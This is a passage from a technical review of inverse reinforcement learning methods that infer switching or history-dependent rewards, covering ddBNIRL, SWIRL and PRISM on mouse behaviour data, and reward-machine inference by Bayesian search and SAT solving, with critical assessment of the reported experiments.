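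ddBNIRL-T can fit both recordings, but predicting from it is harder because the model needs to know the time as well as the state. Suppose a recording of the figure of eight ends after a right loop, and the model has correctly put all the left loops in one group and all the right loops in another. The next step is closer in time to the last right loop than to the last left loop, and the same holds for every earlier pair of loops. Whatever falling score the analyst chooses, the model will therefore consider another right loop at least as likely as a left one. With $f(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta/5}$, and ignoring the possibility of a new subgoal, it gives going right a probability of 0.65. The assumption that goals persist helps to divide up a recording, but here it predicts the wrong turn.

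If the agent runs three laps and then stops, a model that assumes the last goal persists correctly predicts that the agent will stay where it is. If the agent starts the task again, the model has to switch goals at the times in the recording, so failed moves cause the same problem as they do when the state includes a clock.

Whether ddBNIRL-T treats the second lap's goals as the same as the first lap's depends on how $f$ behaves at long distances. Suppose a 200-step lap has four phases of 50 steps each. With the score above, a link between a phase and its counterpart on the next lap has a weight below $10^{-13}$. Merging two phases that clearly share a subgoal multiplies the weight by up to the number of possible subgoals, since the subgoal is then drawn only once. On a grid with 400 candidates, that factor is far too small to offset the low weight, so the model treats every lap as new.

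Šošić and colleagues suggest adding a small constant $\kappa$ to the score so it never falls to zero. With $\kappa = 0.01$, a link between laps has a weight of about 0.01, or 4 after the factor of 400, while a link to the previous step has a weight of 0.82. The model then reuses the first lap's goals for the second lap. In ddBNIRL-S, steps taken from the same state in different laps always share a subgoal, and the constant only affects whether distant states can share one.

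### Tests on a robot arm

Šošić and colleagues tested the spatial model on a cyclic task using a KUKA robot arm. A person guided the arm by hand past a set of markers and back to the start, a real-world version of Michini and How's loop. The researchers made four recordings and reduced them to five samples a second on a grid of 432 squares, each 2 cm wide. The actions were eight directions of motion.

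ddBNIRL-S divided the grid into regions that matched the parts of the task, and its policy followed the cycle smoothly. It was uncertain about the middle of the grid, where there were no data, and a Bayesian method can report that uncertainty instead of hiding it behind a single best guess. The evidence for this success is a map of the regions and the policy, not a score. For the failure of single-reward methods on such tasks, Šošić and colleagues refer to Michini and How.

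Šošić and colleagues tested the temporal model, ddBNIRL-T, numerically on eight recorded tasks. In some of them, the arm drew overlapping strokes in the shape of a flower, which could be separated only by their timing. The researchers marked the true subgoals by hand and measured the distance from each to the inferred subgoal. ddBNIRL-T's median errors were on average more than 70% smaller than BNIRL's, and mostly about the size of a 1 cm grid square. ddBNIRL-T also rescales the Q-values, and Šošić and colleagues credit the improvement to both the rescaling and the use of timing, so the test doesn't show how much timing contributes.

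Another experiment compared ddBNIRL-S with other methods on random MDPs with 100 states and 10 actions. Each set of demonstrations came from a single reward function with rewards at randomly chosen states, and the demonstrator took the best action 90% of the time. When few states had rewards, the subgoal methods did much better than maximum-margin and maximum-entropy IRL. When many states had rewards, BNIRL did badly, while ddBNIRL-S still did best. Using distances during inference worked better than assigning states to BNIRL's subgoals afterwards. These results are good evidence that location helps a subgoal method to generalise, but the experiment didn't test whether the method can detect changes of goal, because the demonstrators never changed goal.

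### A hidden Markov chain over rewards

ddBNIRL-T assumes that goals persist, but it has no notion of one goal following another. Switching-reward models add this. At each step $t$ a hidden variable $z_t$, often called a mode, selects one of several rewards, and the agent acts on that reward. The next mode depends on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities that the learner infers from the data.

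Šošić and colleagues describe three early models of this kind. Surana and Srivastava (2014) gave each hidden mode an MDP, so that the learner divides a recording by what the agent is trying to do, not by changes in how it moves. Nguyen and colleagues (2015) extended a method that sorts whole recordings by their reward, so that the reward could change within a recording. Ranchod and colleagues (2015) extended Surana and Srivastava's model so that several recordings could share skills. This makes the model very flexible, but it is slow because the learner has to solve several IRL problems at each sampling step.

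For an agent that pursues goals A, B and C in turn and then returns to A, the transition matrix is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1-p & p & 0 \\ 0 & 1-p & p \\ p & 0 & 1-p \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the current goal and the columns are the next one. The zeros rule out switches that would break the order. The bottom-left entry takes the agent from the last goal back to A, so each lap repeats the same three goals and adds evidence about their rewards.

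A chain like this also identifies slips better. The earlier odd step had a probability of 0.1 under the current subgoal and 0.9 under another, and BNIRL attributed it to a change of goal with probability 0.8. If there are instead two goals and the agent switches with probability 0.1 at each step, keeping the same goal throughout has weight $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, while switching and immediately switching back has weight $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$. The probability of a slip is therefore 0.9.

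But the chain gets the timing wrong. If the agent drops its goal with probability $p$ at every step, the number of steps $D$ that it spends on a goal has a geometric distribution:

$$P(D = k) = (1-p)^{k-1}\,p$$

A goal's most likely duration is one step, whatever the value of $p$. Suppose A, B and C are ten steps apart and $p = 0.1$, so that a goal lasts ten steps on average. The agent then gives up before arriving 61% of the time and switches exactly on arrival 4% of the time. In the remaining 35% of cases, it arrives and waits another ten steps on average. These durations matter a lot when someone uses the model to predict or reproduce the task, but less when the learner analyses a recording, because the actions usually show roughly where the goal changed.

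On the figure of eight, suppose the agent has two goals, the left loop and the right loop, and switches between them with probability $p$ at each step. A loop takes three steps, so the probability that it wants the other loop at its next choice is

$$\tfrac12\left[1 - (1-2p)^3\right]$$

With $p = 1/3$, a goal lasts one loop on average, but the probability of alternating is only 0.48, slightly worse than a coin toss. Setting $p = 1$ produces perfect alternation, but only because the goal flips at every step and is always the opposite one after three flips. If each loop had one more state, the exponent would be 4 and the probability could never exceed one half.

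### Switching on arrival

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) call a chain of this type open-loop because the next mode doesn't depend on the agent's state. Their model, SWIRL, uses the transition probability $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$, which also depends on the state. They treat Nguyen and colleagues' model as a special case of SWIRL that already has state-dependent transitions.

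With this change, the goal can switch from A to B with probability 1 when the agent reaches A and with probability 0 everywhere else. The agent no longer gives up halfway, and a failed move delays it without changing what it does next. On the figure of eight, the goal changes while the agent is inside a loop, so it arrives at the crossing aiming for the other loop.

The hidden mode now does the same job as a memory of the last place reached, but the agents plan differently. An agent with a single reward and a memory can take later stages of the task into account when it chooses a route. A SWIRL agent chooses its actions as if the current reward will last forever, so it never anticipates a change of goal.

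A model in which the goal can switch when the agent arrives at a particular state still doesn't track how many laps the agent has completed. Suppose one mode rewards clockwise steps on the ring, another rewards staying in state 1, and the agent changes from circling to stopping with probability $q$ each time it returns to state 1. The probability of exactly three laps is $(1-q)^2 q$, which is at most $4/27 \approx 0.15$. For exactly ten laps, the maximum is about 0.04.

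To represent exactly three laps, the model needs a separate circling mode for each lap and one for stopping. With four states, these four modes make 16 combinations, as many as when the analyst adds a lap counter to the state. Because the laps no longer share a goal, the learner would also have to infer the same clockwise reward three times, using a third of the data each time.

### Mice in a labyrinth

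Ke and colleagues developed SWIRL to study animals, whose goals nobody can observe directly. They let the reward within each mode depend on the last $L$ states by treating each sequence of $L$ states as a single state. The learner alternates between estimating which mode was active at each step and updating the rewards and transition probabilities to fit those estimates. They compared four versions of SWIRL.

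| Version | The next mode depends on | The reward within a mode depends on |
|---|---|---|
| I-1 | the current mode | the current state |
| I-2 | the current mode | the current and previous states |
| S-1 | the current mode and state | the current state |
| S-2 | the current mode and state | the current and previous states |

I-1 is equivalent to the method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), and S-1 is equivalent to the method of Nguyen and colleagues. Another baseline was a maximum-entropy method with a single reward.

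Ke and colleagues first tested the models on a simulated task in which an agent travelled between a home square and a water square on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent was more likely to change goal after reaching one of these squares. It was rewarded for arriving at the water square and for leaving it, but not for staying there. The models were trained on 80% of 200 recordings, each 500 steps long. All four versions predicted the remaining recordings better than the single-reward model did. Only S-1 and S-2 reliably identified which goal was active, and only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately. S-2 has the same structure as the process that generated the data, so the result confirms that the learning procedure works but provides little evidence about real animals.

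The second test used data from an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which ten real, thirsty mice spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. One end node supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse had a reason to leave after drinking and come back later. Ke and colleagues cut the data into 238 recordings of 500 steps each.

S-2 predicted held-out recordings better than the other three versions and the single reward. With three modes, it found one reward that was high at the water port, one that was high at the entrance, and one that was high in most other parts of the labyrinth. Ke and colleagues named these water, home and explore. They had not given the model the location of the port or the entrance. Visits to the port mostly came near the end of a water phase, as one would expect if mice change goal on arrival. The simpler versions switched rapidly back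 and forth, and in some of their water phases the mouse never reached the port.

The explore reward also depended on the previous location. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mouse at the port got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7. These values are consistent with the port having just run dry. A change of mode alone therefore didn't explain the mice's round trips, because the best model also included some memory in the rewards. Versions with a memory of three or four states predicted even better than S-2, but divided the recordings in much the same way.

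Ke and colleagues use thirst to justify making switching depend on location. A mouse far from the port has probably been away for some time, so it may be thirsty again. Location then stands in for thirst, which the model leaves out. Keramati and Gutkin's theory would include thirst in the state and keep one reward. Ke and colleagues didn't test SWIRL against such a model.

A third dataset gave a different result about memory. It recorded mice in an empty arena as sequences of nine behaviours, such as sniffing, grooming and running. All the SWIRL versions predicted held-out sequences better than two standard models that switch between patterns of movement without inferring rewards. State-dependent switching helped again, but letting the reward depend on the previous behaviour made the predictions worse. Ke and colleagues attribute this to their preprocessing, which removed rare behaviours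 and merged repeats, so the time between consecutive behaviours in the data varied. The inferred reward had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with the animals' dopamine levels in two of the five modes, and between 0.04 and 0.27 in the other three.

Unlike other recent work that uses a small set of modes, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) infers how strongly an animal draws on each of several behavioural motifs at each moment. It then converts these weights into a reward that can vary over time. It checks the inferred rewards only in discrete environments, where the conversion is tractable.

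### Letting a network decide when to switch

The number of state combinations in SWIRL grows exponentially with the length of its memory. With 127 nodes, a memory of two states already requires $127^2 = 16{,}129$ combinations, and each additional state multiplies that number by 127. PRISM, introduced in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), replaces both the transition table and the fixed memory with a small recurrent neural network. The network processes a recording one step at a time, updates an internal summary of the steps so far, and outputs a probability for each of $K$ goals. Each goal has its own reward, as in SWIRL.

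Their first test is close to a counted task. An agent on a 5 by 5 grid heads for one corner and keeps running into barriers. A hidden counter $c$ goes up by one at each barrier, and the agent switches to the opposite corner with probability $0.15c$, up to a maximum of 0.9. The counter resets when the agent switches. A Markov chain over the two goals can't represent this, because the probability of switching depends on how many barriers the agent has hit.

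PRISM learned from 1,024 recordings to switch goals after repeated encounters with barriers. It predicted held-out behaviour best, though the Markov-chain model did nearly as well. Sheng and colleagues also measured the error in the value of each inferred goal. For the goal of giving up, the average error was 5.60 for PRISM, 6.12 for the Markov chain and 6.74 for a single-reward method. For the original goal, the errors were 2.40, 2.51 and 2.06. Sheng and colleagues state that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but in their table the single-reward method did better on the original one. The experiment shows that a network can track a hidden count, and that in this task the count improved the inferred rewards only modestly.

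On the mouse labyrinth, PRISM with three goals also found water, home and exploration goals. Its average log-likelihood per step on held-out data was $-0.65$, compared with $-0.73$ for S-2. These values correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48 for the mouse's actual move.

This comparison may favour PRISM for two reasons. First, it uses S-2, which is not the strongest version of SWIRL. Ke and colleagues had already found that SWIRL predicts better with a longer memory. More importantly, PRISM's network receives the mouse's current action as part of its input at each step. If the reported score uses the resulting goal probabilities, they already depend on the action that the model is supposed to predict, which would raise the score even if the network's memory were useless. For its score, SWIRL infers the active mode from earlier steps only.

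The same problem could make extra goals look more useful than they are. Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Its log-likelihood rose from $-1.81$ with two goals to $-0.82$ with six and showed no sign of levelling off. They present the results for four goals, which they could name as approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the phases became too short to interpret. The number of goals therefore still depends on the analyst's judgement, as it did in SWIRL, where a fourth mode mostly split exploration in two.

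In principle, PRISM can handle both of the tasks that are difficult for a Markov chain. On the figure of eight, the network only has to store which loop came last. For three laps and a stop, it could count laps internally while using the same circling reward for each. But learning to count laps takes data. One demonstration of three laps contains a single example of stopping, which a network with about 50,000 parameters could fit in many ways, including by stopping after twelve steps. If the network did learn to count, the count would be hard to find among its 128 internal units. By contrast, the reward machines that *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers from behaviour track progress explicitly.

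## Inferring a reward that has memory

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for ordinary reinforcement learning, where a designer usually writes the machine by hand. An IRL learner has to infer the machine from behaviour, without seeing the rewards or the nodes.

### How a reward machine works

A reward machine reads labels, which are observable events attached to states, such as "in room A". It consists of:

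- a finite set of nodes $U$, with a starting node $u_0$
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\ell)$, which gives the next node when the machine reads label $\ell$ in node $u$
- an output function $\delta_r(u,\ell)$, which gives the reward for reading $\ell$ in node $u$.

A separate labelling function $L(s)$ gives the label of each environment state.

Two nodes are enough for the figure of eight. Let the label be "left" for both states on the left loop, "right" for both states on the right loop, and "crossing" for $X$. Node $u_L$ means the agent's last loop was the left one, and $u_R$ means it was the right one.

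| Current node | Reads "left" | Reads "right" | Reads "crossing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_L$ | pays 0, stays in $u_L$ | pays 1, moves to $u_R$ | pays 0, stays in $u_L$ |
| $u_R$ | pays 1, moves to $u_L$ | pays 0, stays in $u_R$ | pays 0, stays in $u_R$ |

Suppose the agent starts at $X$ and the machine starts in $u_R$. When the agent enters the left loop, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and moves to $u_L$. The second state on that loop has the same label, but the machine is now in $u_L$, so it outputs 0. When the agent returns to the crossing, another left loop would give no reward and a right loop would give 1.

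The reward depends on history if one looks only at the environment. To make it Markovian, one combines the environment and the machine into a product MDP, whose states are pairs $(s,u)$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the machine reads the label of $s'$ and updates its node:

$$T'\big((s,u),a,(s',u')\big) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

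$$R'\big((s,u),a,(s',u')\big) = \delta_r(u, L(s'))$$

The reward for a step now depends only on the node in the current pair and the environment state in the next pair. Earlier steps affect it only through the node, which is part of the current state. All the usual tools for MDPs, including Q-values and the softmax choice model, therefore work on the product.

The product for the figure of eight has $5 \times 2 = 10$ pairs. The agent can reach six of them from the start, the same six states that result from splitting the crossing by hand. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that alternates earns 1 every third step, for a discounted return of $1/(1-0.9^3) \approx 3.7$. An agent that always goes left earns 1 on its first loop and nothing afterwards.

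The standard example of a longer cycle is the patrol task, in which a robot visits four rooms on a 4 by 4 grid in the order A, B, C, D. Each square's label is its room. The machine has four nodes, which track the room the robot must reach next. This is A in $u_0$, B in $u_1$, C in $u_2$ and D in $u_3$. If the robot passes through squares labelled A, A, A, B, C, the first A moves the machine to $u_1$, the next two change nothing, and B and C move it to $u_2$ and then $u_3$. Reading D in $u_3$ gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to $u_0$. Every other transition gives a reward of 0. The product of the grid and the machine has $16 \times 4 = 64$ states.

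Because the machine returns to $u_0$, four nodes are enough for any number of rounds. But a machine for exactly three rounds followed by a stop must track both the current round and the next room, which takes twelve nodes and a final one for "finished". *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a variant of the definition with accepting and rejecting nodes, which suits tasks that end in success or failure.

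### Scoring machines with Bayes' rule

Topper and colleagues extend Bayesian IRL from rewards on states to reward machines. They first add the history to each observation, making it a triple $(s_i, \lambda_i, a_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the sequence of labels the agent had seen before taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$.

To score a candidate machine $R$, the learner feeds each $\lambda_i$ through it to find the node the machine would have been in. It then solves the product MDP for that machine and applies the softmax choice model:

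$$P(O \mid R) \propto \prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,\lambda_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,\lambda_i,b,R)}}$$

Candidate machines can place the same observation in different nodes. On the figure of eight, a left turn after a right loop and a left turn after a left loop occur in separate product states under the true machine, where the first has a high probability and the second a low one. Under a one-node machine, both turns occur in the same state and must have the same probability. The order of the choices at the crossing, which ordinary Bayesian IRL ignores, therefore affects the result.

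Ramachandran and Amir average rewards over the posterior, but it's unclear what the average of two machines would be. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine. They assume the learner already knows the number of nodes $n$ and the possible reward values. With $m$ labels and $G$ reward values, a machine is a pair of tables with $nm$ entries each, so there are $n^{nm} G^{nm}$ candidates. The figure of eight, with two reward values, has only 4,096 candidates. The four-room patrol has about 280 trillion, although many of these are the same machine with its nodes renamed.

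Their prior favours machines in which little happens. Each entry of the reward table is zero with probability $p_r = 3/4$, and each entry of the transition table leaves the node unchanged with probability $p_t = 3/5$. The other values share the remaining probability equally. If a machine has $i$ zero rewards and $j$ transitions that stay in the same node, its prior is

$$P(R) \propto p_r^{\,i}\left(\frac{1-p_r}{G-1}\right)^{nm-i} p_t^{\,j}\left(\frac{1-p_t}{n-1}\right)^{nm-j}$$

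With two nodes and two reward values, each additional entry that gives a reward divides the prior by 3, and each additional change of node divides it by 1.5. The learner rejects the machine that never gives a reward, and it rejects machines with unreachable nodes because they are equivalent to smaller machines.

### Searching for the best machine

The search uses simulated annealing, which starts from a random candidate and repeatedly proposes a change. It always accepts an improvement, and it sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape local optima. A parameter called the temperature controls how often it accepts worse candidates, and falls during the search.

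Topper and colleagues found that changing one table entry at a time did not work well, because the search often has to change several entries together before the fit improves. They instead change each entry with a probability that starts at one half and falls until each proposal changes only one or two entries.

They also changed the acceptance rule. Ordinary annealing would raise the whole posterior ratio to the power $1/T_i$, where $T_i$ is the current temperature. Theirs applies the temperature only to the likelihood, and accepts a move from $R_1$ to $R_2$ with probability

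$$\min\left(1,\; \left(\frac{P(O \mid R_2)}{P(O \mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T_i} \frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right)$$

The method uses a high $\alpha$ of 50, because with a low $\alpha$ the true machine can look less plausible than one that fits the data worse. But a high $\alpha$ makes the likelihood ratios so extreme that the prior has no effect. Raising the likelihoods to the power $1/T_i$ makes the ratios less extreme without changing which machine fits better.

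The final temperature also affects the answer, because the algorithm returns the machine with the highest value of $P(O \mid R)^{1/T}P(R)$, where $T$ is the lowest temperature in the search. Suppose the data contain 10,000 actions and one machine gives each action a 1% higher probability than another does. The likelihood ratio is then about $10^{43}$, which would be decisive under Bayes' rule. At $T = 300$, the value used in one of the paper's experiments, the ratio shrinks to 1.4. If the better machine had one more entry that gives a reward, its prior would be 3 times lower with two reward values, and the result would reverse. The algorithm therefore gives the data much less weight than Bayes' rule does, and the analyst sets that weight by tuning $T$. BNIRL has a similar problem, since its number of subgoals depends on the analyst's choice of $\alpha$.

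### Three deliveries

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grids. In the first, the agent has to reach a recharging station while avoiding lava and water. If it gets wet, it has to dry itself with a towel before recharging. In the second, it has to take a cup of coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The third adds a choice between strong coffee, worth 2 on delivery, and weak coffee, worth 1.

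In each test, they ran the search three times and kept the machine with the best score. They then computed an optimal policy for that machine and measured the true reward the policy earned over 100 episodes.

| Task | Nodes | Demonstration | Samples per search | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
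| Coffee | 3 | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could outperform the expert because Topper and colleagues made the expert noisy, while the learner fully optimised the machine it had inferred.

The inferred machines were mostly right. The coffee machine was exactly correct, and the machine for two coffees had one wrong transition, which did not affect optimal behaviour. The recharging machine, unlike the true one, rewarded the agent for recharging while wet. The expert rarely recharged while wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about it. The mistake did not lower the learner's score because the best route did not cross any water.

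All three tasks appear to be one-off deliveries rather than cycles. The perfect score for two coffees is 2.0 over 100 steps, which equals the reward for delivering one strong coffee, and the correct machine has a terminal node. The experiments therefore show that the method can infer a memory of progress through a task, but they don't test whether it can find a machine that returns to its starting node. The method doesn't rule out such a machine, and the patrol task would have been an easy test.

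Topper and colleagues also write in their abstract that their method "compares favorably" to an existing one that learns yes-or-no rewards, but they report no score for the existing method. They judged it too slow to run because it has to compare every pair of candidate rules before the search begins. Its inventors used 930 candidates. These tests involve millions of machines, and Topper and colleagues estimate that processing the resulting trillions of pairs would take weeks or months. The comparison is therefore about running time and does not show which method infers better rewards.

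### Comparing behaviour after different histories

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) use logical constraints instead of scores. They assume the agent receives a bonus for randomness on top of its reward, which gives it a unique optimal softmax policy. On the figure of eight, with a bonus weight of 1, the agent chooses the right loop with probability 0.73 after a left loop and 0.27 after a right loop.

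The learner can't see the nodes, so it can't observe the policy $\pi(a \mid s,u)$ on the product directly. It can observe how the agent behaves in state $s$ after a sequence of labels $\sigma$. Shehab and colleagues name this the prefix tree policy:

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a \mid s,\sigma) = \pi\big(a \mid s,\, \delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)\big)$$

Here $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the node that the machine reaches after reading all of $\sigma$.

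The central lemma of Shehab and colleagues is that if an agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes, because the same state and node would have given the same probabilities. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. Hyde and Santos draw a similar conclusion from conflicting rewards. The lemma compares probabilities rather than single actions, so an agent that chooses every action by tossing a coin produces no negative examples, because its probabilities are the same after every history.

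The lemma only works in one direction. Two histories that lead to the same behaviour may still lead to different nodes.

### Turning the search into a logic puzzle

The learner now needs a machine that keeps every negative example apart. Shehab and colleagues express this as a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables meets a set of constraints. Efficient general-purpose solvers exist for such problems. The variable $b_{ikj}$ is true if label $k$ moves the machine from node $i$ to node $j$, and the constraints are:

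- In every node, each label leads to exactly one next node.
- The two histories in a negative example lead to different nodes.
- If a label moves the machine into a node, reading the same label again leaves it there. This "non-stuttering" condition is optional, and suits tasks in which it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in one place.

The algorithm starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution, so it returns a machine with as few nodes as possible. Only the theoretical guarantee requires an upper bound on the number of nodes.

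The figure of eight is small enough to solve by hand. One node is not enough, because every history leads to it and the agent behaves differently after left and right loops. With two nodes and three labels, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible transition tables. The learner knows how the agent behaves at the crossing initially, after any one loop, and after any two loops. The histories after which the agent prefers left must all lead to one node, and those after which it prefers right must all lead to the other.

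Only two of the 64 tables satisfy this. One is the true machine described above, where the node always records the last loop. In the other, the machine switches nodes every time the agent passes the crossing, and entering a loop sets the node so that the switch gives the right result. The non-stuttering condition leaves the true machine as the only solution. It excludes the second table because reading "crossing" twice would switch nodes twice.

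This inference relies on the agent's occasional mistakes, because an agent that alternated perfectly would never do two left loops in a row, and the learner couldn't see how it would behave afterwards. Without those histories and without the non-stuttering condition, ten of the 64 tables would remain.

The SAT solution gives only the nodes and the transitions between them. A second step finds the rewards by ordinary IRL on the product MDP, where the reward may depend only on the node and the next label.

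### How much history is enough

A machine that explains behaviour after short histories might still fail on longer ones. Shehab and colleagues prove that this can't happen beyond a certain length. If the environment has $|S|$ states and the machine has at most $u_{\max}$ nodes, the learner needs the prefix tree policy only for histories of up to

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

labels. The algorithm then returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, which means that an agent with either machine would behave in the same way after every history that can occur. It need not be the same machine.

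The proof runs the true and learned machines side by side over the same history. Each step gives a triple of the environment state, the true machine's node and the learned machine's node. There are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ triples, so a longer history must contain the same triple twice. Removing the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that the environment allows and that ends in the same triple. Repeating this brings the history within the bound. If two long histories conflict, their shortened versions conflict too, and the learned machine has already had to satisfy the constraint from those shortened versions.

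Much shorter histories were enough in the experiments. The last column below gives the formula's value for each example, with $u_{\max}$ set to the number of nodes in the true machine.

| Task | Environment states | History length used | Negative examples | Solver time (seconds) | Length the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol of four rooms | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 | 256 |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 | 144 |
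| Stacking blocks in three arrangements | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 | 540 |
| Stacking while avoiding one arrangement | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 | 960 |

For the patrol, the solver found six machines, all identical to the true machine except for the names of the three nodes other than the starting one. The method therefore recovered a cyclic task. Without the non-stuttering condition, the solver reached the same result from 168,341 negative examples in about seven seconds.

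The hallway made the task harder because the robot has to pass through it between rooms, which lengthens the shortest history that leads to the fourth node from A, B, C to A, hallway, B, hallway, C. With histories of up to nine labels, the method still recovered the machine up to renaming. It also did so for the three block arrangements.

In the last task, if the robot builds two arrangements in order, it earns 1 at every step afterwards. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement on the way, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, its actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random and the learner can't tell success from failure. The solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines with up to four nodes, but only one smaller machine, apart from renaming, when limited to three.

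### Working from recordings

These results assume that the learner knows the agent's exact action probabilities after every history up to the chosen length. In practice, the learner has to estimate them by counting actions in recordings. Two histories that lead to the same node will then have slightly different action frequencies by chance, and treating every difference as a negative example could rule out the true machine.

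Shehab and colleagues extend the method to finite data in two ways. They accept a negative example only if the difference in frequencies passes a statistical threshold. They also replace the SAT problem, which requires every constraint to hold, with weighted MAX-SAT, which maximizes the total weight of the satisfied constraints, so that a few wrongly accepted negative examples do less harm.

They simulated runs of 20 steps on the two stacking tasks and counted the machines that remained.

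| Simulated runs | Machines left, three arrangements | Machines left, with one arrangement to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 4 | not reported |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

For the three arrangements, a million runs left only the true machine and a renamed copy of it. After 5,000 runs, a rival that differed from the true machine in a single transition also remained. For the task with a forbidden arrangement, even a million runs did not rule out such a rival, because the histories that would rule it out are rare once the robot is acting at random. Michini and How's loop experiment, by comparison, used five demonstrations. The simulated tasks are small, so the data needed to identify a machine fully may be a serious practical limit, although a few thousand runs can leave a list of candidates short enough for a person to inspect.

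Shehab and colleagues also tested the method on 200 recordings of water-restricted mice, each with 22 state-action pairs. It inferred a unique reward machine with two nodes. The machine is consistent with the mice's observed behaviour, but its rewards explain their choices only slightly better than chance. The distance between the policy estimated from the recordings and the policy produced by the inferred reward was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a policy that picks actions at random. Allowing a third node gave a distance of 2.71. The recordings were very sparse, and about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, so the researchers had to raise these to 0.05 before they could compute a reward. These results are weak evidence that the mice's behaviour has the structure of a reward machine.

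### Learning the labels as well

Labels can supply much of what the learner would otherwise have to infer. If they mark which squares belong to rooms A, B, C and D, the learner already has the patroller's division of the grid and only has to infer the order of the rooms. An analyst needs some understanding of the task to choose these labels, just as they would to add a battery level or a lap count to the state.

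*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. It indexes the agent's behaviour by the sequence of states visited, and has the solver find both a label for each state and the transitions between nodes. The lemma and the bound of $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ on history length still hold.

In one test, a robot in a 4 by 4 warehouse alternates between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of up to nine states, the solver found twelve solutions, all renamings of the true one. It gave separate labels to the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone, and a common label to all the other squares. For the patrol of four rooms, it recovered both the machine and the rooms, again with histories of up to nine states. Histories of up to six states had been enough when the labels were supplied.

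Computation is the main obstacle, because the number of possible state histories grows exponentially with their length. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine states produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. The solver received only a sample of these.

The remedy is to choose which histories to examine. After solving the problem with short histories, the algorithm searches for a pair of longer ones that half of the remaining machines send to the same node and half send to different nodes. It then queries the agent's action probabilities after each history. If the probabilities differ, it eliminates the machines that send both histories to the same node. If they are the same, it can't eliminate any machines, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

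On the patrol task, the algorithm started with 1,152 candidates and examined up to 250 pairs at each length. In the better of two settings, about 97% of 30 trials reached the correct solution, up to renaming, by length 13. Choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average. In a separate comparison, the selective method took about half as long as the exhaustive one and stored less than 1% as much data for its negative examples.

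This version again assumes exact knowledge of the agent's behaviour, and the selective method also requires a way to query any history. A simulator can answer such queries, but someone watching a person or an animal would have to wait for the right history to occur or arrange for it. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method, and suggest adding the statistical treatment from their earlier paper.

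### Inferring a yes-or-no rule

Some methods infer a rule that a whole run either satisfies or breaks, such as "get dry before recharging", instead of a reward that gives different amounts along the way. Such a rule is a history-dependent reward with only two values. Hyde and Santos point out that an automaton that only accepts or rejects is less expressive than a reward machine, and that a complex reward may need several such automata. For example, a rule for delivering coffee can't also represent a preference for strong coffee over weak.

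Rules are easier to combine than rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of "avoid obstacles" and "reach the goal", which one can join with "and". Adding two rewards requires weighting them against each other, and with the wrong weights the agent might hit an obstacle to reach the goal sooner.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) searches a pool of candidate rules for the most probable one, using a likelihood based on maximum entropy. This is the rival method that Topper and colleagues found too slow. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts a related form of IRL to the same problem and reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification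 Search* (2021) deals with the often infinite number of possible rules by turning the search into a series of simpler problems, such as finding a small automaton consistent with a set of example strings.

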